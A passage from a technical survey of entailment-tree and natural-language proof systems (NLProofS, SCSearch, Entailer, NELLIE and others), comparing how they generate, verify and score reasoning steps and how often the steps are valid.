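Some of EntailmentWriter's failures are real. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 individual steps from trees that had not matched the gold tree. They judged 30 of the steps correct and another 13 nearly correct. The remaining failures were of three kinds:

- In 47%, the conclusion did not follow from the premises. The model had used a fact that appeared elsewhere in its input but was not among the premises it cited.
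- In 41%, the conclusion merely repeated one of the premises. The researchers suspect that the model learned this from the training trees, where conclusions often share many words with their premises.
- In 12%, the conclusion was correct but differed from the gold one or did not help to prove the hypothesis.

Sanyal and colleagues later raised the problem of uncited facts with ProofWriter, and designed FaiRR to avoid it.

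Dalvi and colleagues also looked at 50 whole trees that had failed. About half had missing or incorrect leaves. In one, the question was why mosquitoes move toward carbon dioxide, and the answer was that it helps them find food. The model left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so the tree could not connect animals with food. About a quarter of the 50 trees were valid but had been counted as failures.

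In about a fifth, the leaves were right but the steps were wrong. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. A few trees contained conclusions that no later step used, or stated the hypothesis too early and then derived it again.

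### MetGen restricts each step to one kind of inference

Hong and colleagues built their system, MetGen, to make individual steps more reliable. It divides the work between a set of modules, which write the steps, and a controller, which chooses among them. Each module performs one of three kinds of inference on two premises:

- **Substitution** applies a general statement to a particular case. A planet's mass causes the pull of gravity on that planet, and Earth is a planet, so Earth's mass causes the pull of gravity on Earth.
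- **Conjunction** merges the details of two statements. Splashing chemicals can harm the eyes, and chemicals sometimes splash during experiments, so chemicals that splash during experiments can harm the eyes.
- **If-then** applies a rule. If one thing requires another, the other is important to it. Star formation requires nuclear fusion, so fusion is important to star formation.

Hong and colleagues labeled 400 steps from EntailmentBank by hand and found 211 substitutions, 105 conjunctions and 84 if-then inferences. Each module in their system has a forward version, which takes two premises and writes a conclusion, and a backward version, which takes a conclusion and one premise and writes the missing premise. They first trained the modules on examples made from Wikipedia sentences. For instance, a program can split "Slime molds like Physarum polycephalum are useful for studying cytoplasmic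 streaming" into a fact about slime molds, a fact about what kind of thing Physarum polycephalum is, and a conclusion. They then trained the modules on steps from EntailmentBank.

The controller scores every possible pair of sentences and passes the most promising pairs to the modules. It then scores the resulting partial trees and keeps the ten best for the next round.

Each MetGen module, like FaiRR's composer, receives only the sentences it is supposed to combine. In a sample of steps from the distractor task, 17% of EntailmentWriter's steps relied on a missing premise, compared with 2% of MetGen's. Only 38% of EntailmentWriter's steps were valid, compared with 70% of MetGen's.

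The automatic score shows little of this improvement. With separate modules, MetGen matched 37.0% of gold trees in the gold-leaves task and 28.0% in the distractor task, only about two points more than the much larger EntailmentWriter. One reason is that MetGen always combines exactly two premises, so it scores zero on the 26% of test questions where the gold tree has a step with three or more. Student judges saw a larger difference on the 100 questions they rated. In the gold-leaves task, they accepted 53% of MetGen's trees and 46% of the smaller EntailmentWriter's, while MetGen's automatic score was only one point higher. But they rejected 61% of MetGen's trees in the distractor task.

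In the full-corpus task, MetGen matched 8.6% of the gold trees and EntailmentWriter matched 2.9%. Both systems worked from the same retrieved sentences, so poor retrieval was not the only reason for EntailmentWriter's low score.

The controller seems to contribute more than the types of inference, despite the emphasis on them. When Hong and colleagues trained a single module without type labels, the score on the distractor task fell from 27.4% to 25.9%. When they replaced the controller with a simple rule that preferred sentences similar to the hypothesis, the score fell from 28.0% to 3.2%.

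### IRGR searches again after each step

Ribeiro and colleagues focused on the missing leaves. A search based on the hypothesis finds sentences that resemble it, so it can miss leaves deep in a tree, which often don't. For example, a tree explaining why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack to breathe includes the leaf "a human is a kind of animal", which shares almost no words with the hypothesis.

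Their system, IRGR (Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner), alternates between retrieving sentences and writing steps:

1. The retriever looks for sentences related to the hypothesis.
2. The generator, a version of T5 with less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest one, writes one step from those sentences.
3. The retriever searches again, using the hypothesis together with the new step.
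4. The cycle repeats until a step concludes with the hypothesis.

The first search has no earlier step to guide it, so the retriever picks the first 15 sentences by their similarity to the hypothesis alone, then finds the rest one at a time, adding each to the query before looking for the next.

IRGR matched 11.5% of gold trees in the full-corpus task. It matched 8.2% when limited to one round of retrieval, and 3.2% when the search in that round also used only the hypothesis. So nearly all of its advantage over EntailmentWriter comes from better searching. Writing one step at a time made little difference when the leaves were supplied. IRGR scored 32.1% in the gold-leaves task, and an EntailmentWriter of the same size scored 33.5%. In the distractor task, IRGR scored 21.8% and EntailmentWriter scored 20.9%.

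Better retrieval helped only with small trees. IRGR did not match any gold tree with three or more steps in the full-corpus task, or any with more than four steps in the other two tasks. Its retriever still missed deeper leaves more often, with missed leaves averaging 3.0 steps below the hypothesis, compared with 2.3 for those it found.

A model can also avoid retrieval by writing the leaves itself. Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of EntailmentWriter that receives only a question and its answer, and tested it on a separate set of questions covering several subjects. The model explained why someone should ice an injured ankle by writing that icing an injured body part can reduce the pain and that an ankle is a body part. About 35% of the trees they checked were valid and did more than restate the answer. About a quarter of the rest were valid but largely repeated the question and answer.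 This approach avoids the problem of missing sentences, but the leaves no longer come from a trusted collection, and the model sometimes wrote false or nonsensical ones.

### Later systems and large language models

By early 2024, the best automatic scores had risen only modestly. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small version of T5 to choose the premises for each step, while a separate model wrote the conclusions. The reward was 1 for a step that matched the gold tree, −0.5 for a step left out of the final tree and −1 for a wrong step. SEER matched 40.6% of gold trees in the gold-leaves task, 34.7% in the distractor task and 12.9% in the full-corpus task. In the first two tasks, it was less than two percentage points ahead of NLProofS, an earlier system.

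SEER's reward uses the same matching procedure as the test, so SEER may have learned how the annotators arrange trees as well as how to reason. However, Chen and colleagues examined 50 of its failed trees from the distractor task and found that only 10% were valid. If that rate holds for all its failures, about 41% of its trees in that task were valid. In the full-corpus task, 58% of the failures involved a gold leaf that the retriever had not found, so better reasoning could not have fixed them.

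Chen and colleagues also tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the full-corpus task. Across three prompting methods, each with three worked examples, it matched between 10.5% and 11.0% of the gold trees. SEER did slightly better; it is a far smaller model but was trained on more than a thousand EntailmentBank trees.

These scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 reasoned badly. GPT-4 had only three examples to learn how large the annotators' steps are and which obvious facts they include, and any difference from their trees counts as an error. Its F1 scores for leaves, between 43% and 46%, were also close to SEER's 47%, so both seem to have had trouble finding the right sentences. Chen and colleagues report only automatic scores for GPT-4, not how many of its trees a person would accept.

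Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on school math problems, which they scored in a similar way, by comparing the model's reasoning with a gold diagram. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-4 answered 94% correctly, but its reasoning matched the diagram for only 10%. They attribute this to false statements in GPT-4's reasoning. That may explain some of the mismatches, but a model can also solve a problem correctly by a different route from the one in the diagram.

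Researchers seem to have published few scores for newer large language models on whole EntailmentBank trees, so it is unclear how well the models of 2025 and 2026 would do. GPT-4's scores are a poor guide because models have improved so much since. Some researchers now use EntailmentBank more narrowly. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025), for example, splits the trees into single steps and treats each one as a separate test of entailment.

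There are also few alternatives to matching a gold tree. In *LogicTree* (2025), which covers five sets of logic problems rather than science questions, people check the proofs by hand. They accept a proof if every step in the chain leading to the hypothesis is valid, and ignore unrelated attempts. By this measure, GPT-4o with an earlier method called Cumulative Reasoning produced correct proofs for 54% to 92% of problems, depending on the set. Checking by hand avoids penalizing a valid proof for being arranged differently from a gold tree, but someone has to read every proof.

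*ARCHE* (2025) automates part of the checking for a different kind of reasoning tree. A program checks the tree for errors in structure and logic, and if it finds any, the model is prompted to write the tree again. How often a model needs a second attempt measures the quality of its first attempts. This measure doesn't require a gold tree, but it reflects only the errors that the program can detect.

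## How does a system search forward from facts without inventing steps?

Dalvi and colleagues examined EntailmentWriter's faulty steps and found that the most common fault was a conclusion that did not follow from the cited premises. The model can write such conclusions because its input includes the hypothesis. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example in which the hypothesis is "The next new moon will occur on June 30." EntailmentWriter cited two premises, that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred. It concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, a date that neither premise mentions.

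Neither premise mentions a date, so together they support only the conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one. The model's conclusion still fits the rest of the proof, because June 2 is exactly 28 days before June 30. Yang and colleagues attribute the date to the hypothesis, though the model may have taken it from the question or from another fact in its input.

Training encourages this kind of invention. A model like EntailmentWriter learns to write trees that end in the hypothesis and never learns from examples of bad steps. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, point out that it can also write the hypothesis before citing enough premises to support it.

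One remedy for invented steps is to withhold the hypothesis from the model that writes the conclusions, as ProofWriter's iterative version and FaiRR do. The model then has to rely on the premises, but it has no basis for choosing conclusions that will be useful. Even 25 science sentences form 300 pairs, and most of the conclusions drawn from them may be valid but irrelevant to the question.

Two systems from 2022 address this dilemma in opposite ways. SCSearch, by Bostrom and colleagues, withholds the hypothesis from the step generator and uses it only to choose which sentences to combine. NLProofS, by Yang and colleagues, gives the hypothesis to the step generator and trains a second model to detect invented steps.

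### SCSearch uses the hypothesis only for steering

SCSearch has three models and a program that coordinates them:

1. A scoring model rates each pair of sentences by how likely it is to help prove the hypothesis.
2. The program takes the pair with the highest score. The step generator, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, receives only those two sentences and writes a conclusion.
3. A checking model estimates whether the conclusion entails the hypothesis. If the estimate is above 0.81, the search ends.
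4. Otherwise, the program adds the conclusion to the available sentences and takes the next pair, for up to 20 steps.

To train the scoring model, Bostrom and colleagues took premises that appear together in EntailmentBank steps and made bad examples by replacing one premise with a random sentence.

Guiding the search with the hypothesis helps most when the facts include distractors. In tests with distractors, a search that tried pairs of statements in the order they became available reached 5% of true hypotheses. Choosing pairs with a trained scoring model raised this to 8% when the model did not receive the hypothesis and to 47% when it did. Without distractors, the search in order of availability reached 34% and the search guided by the hypothesis reached 45%.

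### Can SCSearch reject a false hypothesis?

A system that invents steps can seem to prove false hypotheses, so Bostrom and colleagues also tested whether SCSearch would fail to prove them. They gave it equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. To make a false one, they picked another question that shared many words with the facts, took its hypothesis, and checked by hand that the facts did not support it.

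The reported measure, AUROC, is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| System | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| SCSearch | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| End-to-end model, confidence in its tree | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| End-to-end model, trained to label hypotheses | 0.97 | 0.95 |

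Like EntailmentWriter, the end-to-end models write a whole tree at once. The first trained only on true hypotheses, and its confidence in its trees was almost as high for false hypotheses as for true ones. The second also trained on false hypotheses, and it labels each hypothesis true or false before writing the tree. It separates true hypotheses from false ones better than SCSearch, but the tree can be nonsense without affecting the label.

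This test may be easier than it looks. Yang and colleagues found that a plain RoBERTa classifier could almost perfectly solve a version with randomly swapped hypotheses, because the false hypotheses had few words in common with the facts. The published test uses swaps with more words in common, but a model can probably do well on either version by noticing whether the hypothesis and the facts concern the same subject. SCSearch's scores show that it rarely invents a path to an unrelated claim, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles false claims that closely resemble a true conclusion.

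SCSearch also misses many true hypotheses. At the 0.81 threshold, it reached 49% of them without distractors and 53% with distractors. Bostrom and colleagues deliberately chose a strict threshold. On hand-labeled examples, their checking model recognized only about two-thirds of the conclusions that entailed the hypothesis.

### Are SCSearch's steps more often valid?

Three annotators judged 100 steps from each system without knowing which system had written them. They accepted 82.3% of SCSearch's steps and 65.0% of the end-to-end model's. Assuming that errors are spread evenly over the steps, Bostrom and colleagues estimate that about 58% of SCSearch's trees contain no invalid step, compared with about 35% of the end-to-end model's.

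Withholding the hypothesis accounts for only part of the gain. Unlike the end-to-end model, SCSearch's step generator had also trained on about 120,000 examples made from Wikipedia sentences. Without that extra training, 74.0% of the generator's steps were valid. That is still nine points higher than the end-to-end model, but chance could explain a difference of that size in samples of 100.

A step generator can also make mistakes without access to the hypothesis. SCSearch combined two unrelated premises, that earthquakes can change the earth's surface and that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", and concluded that earthquakes change the surface rapidly. Bostrom and colleagues found that bad conclusions also lead to worse ones. After deriving a garbled sentence about offspring inheriting scars, the model combined it with another sentence and concluded that parents will inherit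 a scar on both knees. The source of such an error is easy to find because each conclusion depends only on the two sentences beneath it.

The final check can still accept a statement that is weaker than the hypothesis. In another case involving the June 30 hypothesis, SCSearch derived "A new moon will occur on june 30 when the moon orbits the earth." The checking model accepted this as entailing that the *next* new moon will occur on June 30. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the model treated "a new moon" as "the next new moon", and that annotators could reasonably disagree about whether this is acceptable.

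### NLProofS adds a verifier

NLProofS's step generator is a version of T5 with 737 million parameters. It receives the hypothesis, the facts and the proof so far, and proposes several next steps. A program discards badly formed steps, such as one that cites a conclusion not yet derived.

The verifier is a RoBERTa model that receives the premises and conclusion of a single step and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Its training requires both valid and invalid steps. The valid ones come from EntailmentBank's trees, but the collection has no invalid ones, so Yang and colleagues generated them automatically in three ways:

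- They removed one or more premises from a valid step.
- They replaced a premise with a distractor that shares words with it.
- They replaced the conclusion with a copy of one of the premises.

The first two methods produce steps whose conclusions, as in the new-moon example, contain something the premises don't provide. The third produces valid but useless steps, and it discourages the copying that Dalvi and colleagues had found in EntailmentWriter.

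These automatic labels are sometimes debatable. Without "Notebook paper is a kind of paper," the step in the recycling example goes directly from "Paper is recyclable" to "Notebook paper is recyclable." Most people would accept that step, but the verifier learns to reject it. It therefore learns something closer to the annotators' standard of completeness than to validity.

The score of a step is the average of the verifier's score and the generator's own probability for the step. NLProofS then scores each sentence in the proof. A given fact scores 1, because the task assumes that it is true. A derived sentence has this score:

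```
score of conclusion = minimum of (score of its step, scores of its premises)
```

The whole proof gets the hypothesis's score, which equals that of the lowest-scoring step. Some other systems multiply the step scores instead, so each uncertain step lowers the proof's score. Under the minimum rule, a proof with ten steps scored 0.9 each gets the same score as a proof with one such step, although the longer proof has more chances to be wrong.

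### How the search improves a proof

The step generator first writes one complete proof by taking its top-ranked step each time. NLProofS then tries to improve that proof. It stores all the sentences and steps in a proof graph, a network that shows which sentences each conclusion comes from, and keeps only the best-scoring derivation of each conclusion.

In each round, the program picks a random part of the graph as a partial proof, the generator proposes steps that would extend it, and the program updates the graph with any step that raises a score or adds a new sentence. The search stops when a round leaves the graph unchanged.

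The recycling example, with illustrative scores, can show one update. Suppose the first proof derives "Notebook paper is recyclable" from "Paper is recyclable" and an irrelevant fact, "Paper is made from trees." This step scores 0.40, so its conclusion does too. The next step combines that conclusion with the definition of "recyclable" to reach the hypothesis. This step scores 0.90, but the hypothesis scores only 0.40 because one of its premises, the conclusion about notebook paper, scores 0.40.

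In the next round, the program picks a partial proof that contains only the given facts. The generator proposes deriving "Notebook paper is recyclable" from "Paper is recyclable" and "Notebook paper is a kind of paper." The verifier scores this step 0.96 and the generator gives it a probability of 0.80, for an average of 0.88. Since both premises are given facts, the conclusion would also score 0.88. That is higher than 0.40, so the new step replaces the old one, and the program recalculates the score of everything above it:

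| Sentence | Calculation after the update | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook paper is recyclable. | min(0.88, 1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Notebook paper can be recycled many times. | min(0.90, 0.88, 1) | 0.40 | 0.88 |

If the generator then proposed reaching the hypothesis directly from "Paper is recyclable" and the definition, and that step scored 0.55, the program would ignore it because the hypothesis already has a better proof.

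A system that commits to each step as it goes could not have repaired the first mistake. The repair also depends on the generator, because the program can only choose among steps the generator proposes.

### How much the verifier contributes

In EntailmentBank's distractor task, 33.3% of NLProofS's trees fully matched the gold tree, compared with 27.7% for a version of MetGen whose modules share most of their parameters. NLProofS also found exactly the right leaves for more questions (58.8% against 46.1%). Its lead in matching whole trees was smaller when the systems were given the gold leaves (38.9% against 36.5%), and it did slightly worse than MetGen in the full-corpus task (6.9% against 8.6%).

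Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They did the same on the open-world version of RuleTaker.

| Version | EntailmentBank: whole trees correct | RuleTaker: answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3% | 99.3% |
| Search without the verifier's scores | 31.9% | 67.0% |
| Search without the generator's scores | 29.7% | 99.3% |
| One step at a time, no search | 31.8% | 64.3% |
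| Whole tree at once, no search | 27.1% | 54.8% |

On EntailmentBank, writing one step at a time added nearly five points. The search and verifier together added only 1.5, about as much as the full system's score varied between training runs. Searching with the verifier's scores alone was worse than not searching.

The verifier matters far more on RuleTaker than on EntailmentBank because RuleTaker includes hypotheses that a system must reject, while every hypothesis in EntailmentBank is provable. On RuleTaker, NLProofS tries to prove both the hypothesis and its negation, which it forms by adding "I don't think" at the front. A simple classifier then compares the scores of the two proofs. The answer is true if only the hypothesis's proof scores high, false if only the negation's does, and unknown if neither does.

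This works only if bad proofs receive low scores. The generator was trained only on valid steps, so it gives good proofs high probabilities but does not reliably give bad ones low probabilities. The verifier was also trained on invalid steps, including some that Yang and colleagues made for RuleTaker by negating the conclusion. SCSearch's experiments point to a weakness like the generator's, since the end-to-end model trained only on true hypotheses assigned about the same confidence to its trees for false hypotheses as to those for true ones.

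Without the verifier, the system answered correctly only about half the time on hypotheses that the theory proves or disproves, but its proofs were correct more than 90% of the time. The generator probably cites much the same facts and rules for a statement as for its negation, and the proof score ignores the wording of the conclusions. Proofs would then be scored as correct even when the system could not tell which of the two statements they proved.

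### Human judgments of the steps

The automatic score on EntailmentBank counts matches with the gold tree, so it measures invention poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore labeled 100 steps from each of three systems by hand. They judged 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps valid, compared with 65% for NLProofS without search and 77% for the full system. The search and verifier thus added 12 points, though the size of the gain is quite uncertain with only 100 steps per system. The labels cover every kind of invalid step, not only those that borrow from the hypothesis.

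These percentages are hard to compare with those for other systems because each research group applied its own standard. Yang and colleagues found 43% for EntailmentWriter, while Bostrom and colleagues found 65% for their own model of the same type. The models differed in size, but the raters may also have differed in strictness. So SCSearch's 82% does not show that its steps are better than those of NLProofS.

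### What limits NLProofS

To find out which model limited the system's performance, Yang and colleagues replaced each one with an "oracle" that had access to the gold trees. The oracle generator proposed its usual steps plus every gold step whose premises were available. The oracle verifier gave gold steps a perfect score. The normal system matched 37.1% of the gold trees on the development questions. The oracle generator raised this by 29.2 percentage points, and the oracle verifier raised it by 0.8.

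Comparing the oracle generator with the oracle verifier makes the verifier look less important than it is. Even a perfect verifier can't help if the generator never proposes the right step, and adding the oracle verifier to the oracle generator gained another 8.9 points. The oracle verifier was also far from perfect, because it had no special knowledge of valid steps that differed even slightly from the gold ones. The oracle generator was given the steps that the scoring program looks for, so part of its gain reflects agreement with the annotators rather than better reasoning.

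Still, the generator needed to offer better choices. Yang and colleagues noticed that many of its proposals were duplicates, such as the same step with its two premises swapped. They suggest that a generator paired with a verifier should propose more varied steps, even if more of them are wrong.

### Invention in newer language models

*LogicTree* (2025) applies SCSearch's division of labor to general-purpose language models. The search starts from one fact, and the language model selects the rules that might apply to it. A separate call to the model then derives one conclusion from a single rule and the relevant facts. If the rule has an unmet condition, the system looks for the missing fact among the given facts and earlier conclusions. The model writes each conclusion without using the hypothesis, then compares the two to see whether the proof is complete. A simple word-matching program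 also uses the hypothesis to decide which facts and rules to try first.

On five sets of logic problems, GPT-4o produced correct proofs for 95.6% of the problems with LogicTree, compared with 72.0% when prompted to write out its reasoning in one pass. The gain can't all come from withholding the hypothesis, because LogicTree also takes more steps and keeps a record of every conclusion. Steering the search again reduced the number of steps. On ProofWriter problems, trying the facts and rules in the chosen order took 23.5 steps on average, while random order took 47 and was less accurate. But LogicTree needs facts and rules to be stated explicitly and listed separately, so it can't be used on most ordinary text.

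Without such controls, newer models still write bad proofs when asked to prove a false statement. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where there is no fixed list of premises and the model can also invent facts. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems from 2025 so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement, and an expert checked the changes. GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate among ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels for 95% of the 250 responses checked.

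On problems that called for a written proof, GPT-5 tried to prove the false version 47.7% of the time when it had failed to solve the original problem, but only 21.5% of the time when it had solved it. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the two rates were within one percentage point of each other.

In a university algebra example from *QEDBENCH* (2026), the model o3-deep-research was asked to prove a false statement. Its proof relied on the false claim that polynomials in two variables form a "principal ideal domain", a property that polynomials can have in one variable but not in two. As with June 2 in the new-moon proof, the model added an unsupported claim to reach the required conclusion.

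These results involve models that have since been replaced, but the problem remained in May 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA Math Olympiad, but also that language models "frequently claim to prove false statements" drawn from recent research. Petrov and colleagues found that different prompts and further training each reduced the problem considerably, but neither eliminated it.

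## How does a system work backward from a candidate answer?

SCSearch and NLProofS combine supplied facts, but most questions come without a list of facts. A system that works backward from an answer doesn't need one, because a language model can write the premises. Entailer does this for multiple-choice questions and picks the option whose proof scores highest.

Tafjord and colleagues wanted a model's answers to follow from its own "beliefs". They count a model as believing a sentence if it answers "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true. They call a proof "truthful" if it reflects these beliefs, so a truthful proof can contain false sentences.

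### One model with three tasks

Entailer first turns each answer option into a hypothesis. If a question has no options, another system proposes some candidate answers. A single T5 model with 11 billion parameters then performs three tasks:

- Given a hypothesis, it writes a set of premises that might entail it.
- Given any sentence, it outputs a probability that the sentence is true, called the direct score.
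- Given some premises and a conclusion, it outputs a probability that the premises entail the conclusion, whether or not they are true.

The same model therefore both generates and verifies steps, whereas NLProofS uses a separate verifier model. EntailmentBank lacks bad examples, so Tafjord and colleagues had an early version of Entailer write one-step proofs for the wrong answers to EntailmentBank's training questions. One of these was the proof that a rabbit has six legs. Crowd workers labeled the premises and the step separately in 3,673 of these proofs, so the model could learn that a valid step may rest on a false premise. These examples are mistakes that a model made, while Yang and colleagues created theirs by altering correct steps.

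### How Entailer scores a proof

In one of the examples that Tafjord and colleagues give, the model is unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity but confident about two premises that entail it. With illustrative numbers, the proof looks like this:

```
A suit of armor conducts electricity.     direct score 0.60
├── A suit of armor is made of metal.     direct score 0.95
└── Metals conduct electricity.           direct score 0.97

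score of the step                         0.96
proof score = 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96          0.88
```

Entailer's best configuration generates six sets of premises for the hypothesis. It discards any set in which a premise, or the step from the premises to the hypothesis, scores below 0.5, then keeps the set whose scores have the highest product.

Entailer then treats each premise as a new hypothesis and tries to prove it, down to a maximum depth of three steps. It keeps the proof of a premise only if the proof scores higher than the premise's direct score. For example, it might try to derive "A suit of armor is made of metal" from "A suit of armor is made of steel" (0.96) and "Steel is a metal" (0.99), with a step score of 0.98. The product is 0.93, which is lower than the premise's direct score of 0.95, so Entailer drops this proof and the premise remains a leaf. If the sentence about steel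 armor had scored 0.99, the product would have been 0.96. Entailer would have kept the extra step, raising the score of the whole proof from 0.88 to 0.89.

The top hypothesis is an exception to this rule. Entailer always gives it a proof of at least one step so that it can compare the options by their proofs. A user may therefore see a proof whose score is lower than the model's direct score for the same answer.

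Multiplying the scores treats them as independent probabilities and penalizes longer proofs. Six scores of 0.97 give a product of only 0.83. A product also barely penalizes proofs that restate the hypothesis. If the model gives a wrong answer a direct score of 0.90, a paraphrase of that answer will probably score about 0.90 too, and the step from the paraphrase to the answer will score close to 1. The proof then scores almost 0.90 even though it contains no argument.

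### Accuracy with and without proofs

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on two sets of questions it had not trained on. The science questions in OpenBookQA (OBQA) usually combine a scientific principle with an everyday fact, and those in QuaRTz are about how one quantity affects another.

| How the system chooses its answer | OBQA (500 questions) | QuaRTz (557 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proof score | 75.2% | 75.4% |
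| Highest direct score | 75.2% | 74.1% |

The scores on QuaRTz differ by about seven questions, so choosing answers by proof had no clear effect on accuracy. On OBQA the totals were equal, but in 51 cases the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong, so the proofs presumably corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

When Entailer chose between its direct answer and its proof-based answer by taking the one with higher confidence, its choice differed from the answer with the best proof on 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions. This mode reduced faithfulness without significantly improving accuracy.

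Searching for proofs also takes time. Entailer needed about six minutes per four-option question when it searched to a depth of three, and about 80 seconds when it stopped at one step. The deeper search did not significantly change its accuracy, though it can show a reader more of the reasoning.

### What people thought of the proofs

Six annotators compared Entailer's proofs with explanations from Macaw, a question-answering system. They rated 100 pairs without knowing that the explanations came from two different systems. The annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. Overall, they preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

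They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises to be correct. They marked only one of the others as incorrect and were unsure about the rest, which were mostly vague, such as "Claws are used for cracking open shells."

These ratings cover a favorable sample, since every proof had a single step and supported a correct answer. In the full test on OBQA, about two-thirds of the proofs had a depth of two or three, which gives more chances for error. People might also be more critical of proofs for wrong answers, which must contain at least one bad premise or step if the question is sound. Macaw is also a weak comparison, because its explanations are free text that need not entail the answer. Tafjord and colleagues did not have the annotators rate a version of Entailer without self-checking, because they reasoned that it would necessarily be worse. The ratings therefore don't show how much self-checking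 contributed.

### Why proofs led to wrong answers

Tafjord and colleagues examined the 51 OBQA questions for which the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Plants in a desert grow closer together because a shortage of water forces them to. |
| Near-tautology | 20% | One premise repeats the hypothesis in slightly different words. |
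| Flawed question | 20% | It is unclear whether "animal" includes humans. |
| Plainly invalid step | 10% | New leaves begin to grow in fall because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow. |
| Reasoning backward from a rule | 9% | Cooking requires building a fire because it requires heat and fire can provide heat. |
| Exception to a general statement | 8% | Strawberries have their seeds inside because fruits often do. |

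Bad reasoning accounts for 47% of these failures and false beliefs for 33%. The sample leaves out questions that the model got wrong both when answering directly and when using a proof. False beliefs may be more common among those questions, because a false belief is likely to cause errors in both the direct answer and the proof.

Entailer checks a premise by asking the model that wrote it whether the premise is true. This can catch a careless error, but not a false belief that the model holds with confidence, because the model may well write the false premise and then judge it true.

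### Grounding the leaves in a collection of facts

One remedy is to accept a leaf only if a trusted text supports it. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022) do this in *NELLIE* with WorldTree, the collection of science facts behind EntailmentBank. They modeled NELLIE on expert systems, older programs that derived conclusions from facts and rules written by specialists. NELLIE keeps the facts but uses a language model to generate the rules as needed.

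To prove a hypothesis, NELLIE can proceed in three ways:

1. It looks for a fact in the collection that entails the hypothesis by itself.
2. It generates two premises that together entail the hypothesis, then tries to prove each of them.
3. It retrieves a fact to serve as one premise, generates a second premise to go with it, and tries to prove the second.

A branch ends only when it reaches a fact in the collection or a statement in the question itself, such as a description of an experiment. This makes the search much harder, because most valid ways of breaking up a hypothesis produce premises that are true but missing from the collection. Entailer considers at most a few dozen sets of premises, while NELLIE has to consider hundreds or thousands. To improve its chances, NELLIE also generates premises from templates that match common forms in WorldTree, such as "___ is a kind of ___".

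NELLIE still uses a model to check whether each generated premise is true, but only to discard bad candidates early. Like NLProofS, it gives a proof the score of its weakest part rather than the product of all the parts' scores.

Weir and colleagues compared NELLIE with their own versions of Entailer on the multiple-choice questions behind EntailmentBank:

| System | Parameters | Leaves must come from a text | Correct answers |
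|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE | 3 billion | yes | 71.4% |
| Entailer, depth up to 3 | 3 billion | no | 48.7% |
| Entailer, one step | 3 billion | no | 64.9% |
| Entailer, depth up to 3 | 11 billion | no | 73.2% |

NELLIE was nearly as accurate as an Entailer model almost four times its size, so requiring grounded leaves need not reduce accuracy much. The comparison favors NELLIE in one respect, because most of the facts in the human-written trees for these questions came from WorldTree. On OBQA, which also needs everyday facts that WorldTree lacks, NELLIE's accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points when the researchers added those facts to its collection. On the EntailmentBank questions, NELLIE most often failed because it found no proof for the correct option.

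Grounding makes the leaves of a proof more trustworthy, but not the steps. NELLIE concluded that planting a tree harms an ecosystem from two acceptable facts: planting trees is a human activity, and human activity can harm an ecosystem. In another proof, it concluded that sound can travel only through solids because solids are made of matter and sound travels only through matter. Weir and colleagues read 50 trees for answers that NELLIE got right and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had a step that left something out.

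Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, later filled gaps in a collection by having GPT-4 write the facts it would use to answer 854 science questions. They pooled these facts and used them alongside Wikipedia as a source of leaves for new questions on the same topics. A search program called TreeWise then found a grounded proof for 92% of the correct answers, up from 84% with Wikipedia alone. Accuracy rose from 69% to 78%.

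About three-quarters of the knowledge in those proofs came from facts that GPT-4 wrote, some of which may be false, so "grounded" means something weaker here than in NELLIE. The advantage over Entailer is that people can inspect the facts before the system uses them. A reduced set of 1,000 facts supported about as many proofs as the much larger WorldTree, though it raised accuracy by only four points. For a similar set of medical facts, two senior medical students rated how useful each fact would be in an exam, not whether it was true.

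### Repairing contradictory beliefs

A model may also label two sentences as true when they can't both be. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unclear what the model believes, and Entailer does not address the problem. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When asked about each animal separately, the model answers "yes" both times, with higher confidence for the spider.

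Their system, REFLEX, uses Entailer to collect the model's beliefs about all the answer options in one network, then looks for the cheapest way to make them agree. It generates premises for each option, premises for those premises, and the negation of every statement. The model labels each statement true or false with a certain confidence. A network contains more than 350 items on average, linked by three kinds of rule:

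- If the premises of a step are true, its conclusion should be true.
- Exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true.
- At least one answer option must be true, and preferably no more than one.

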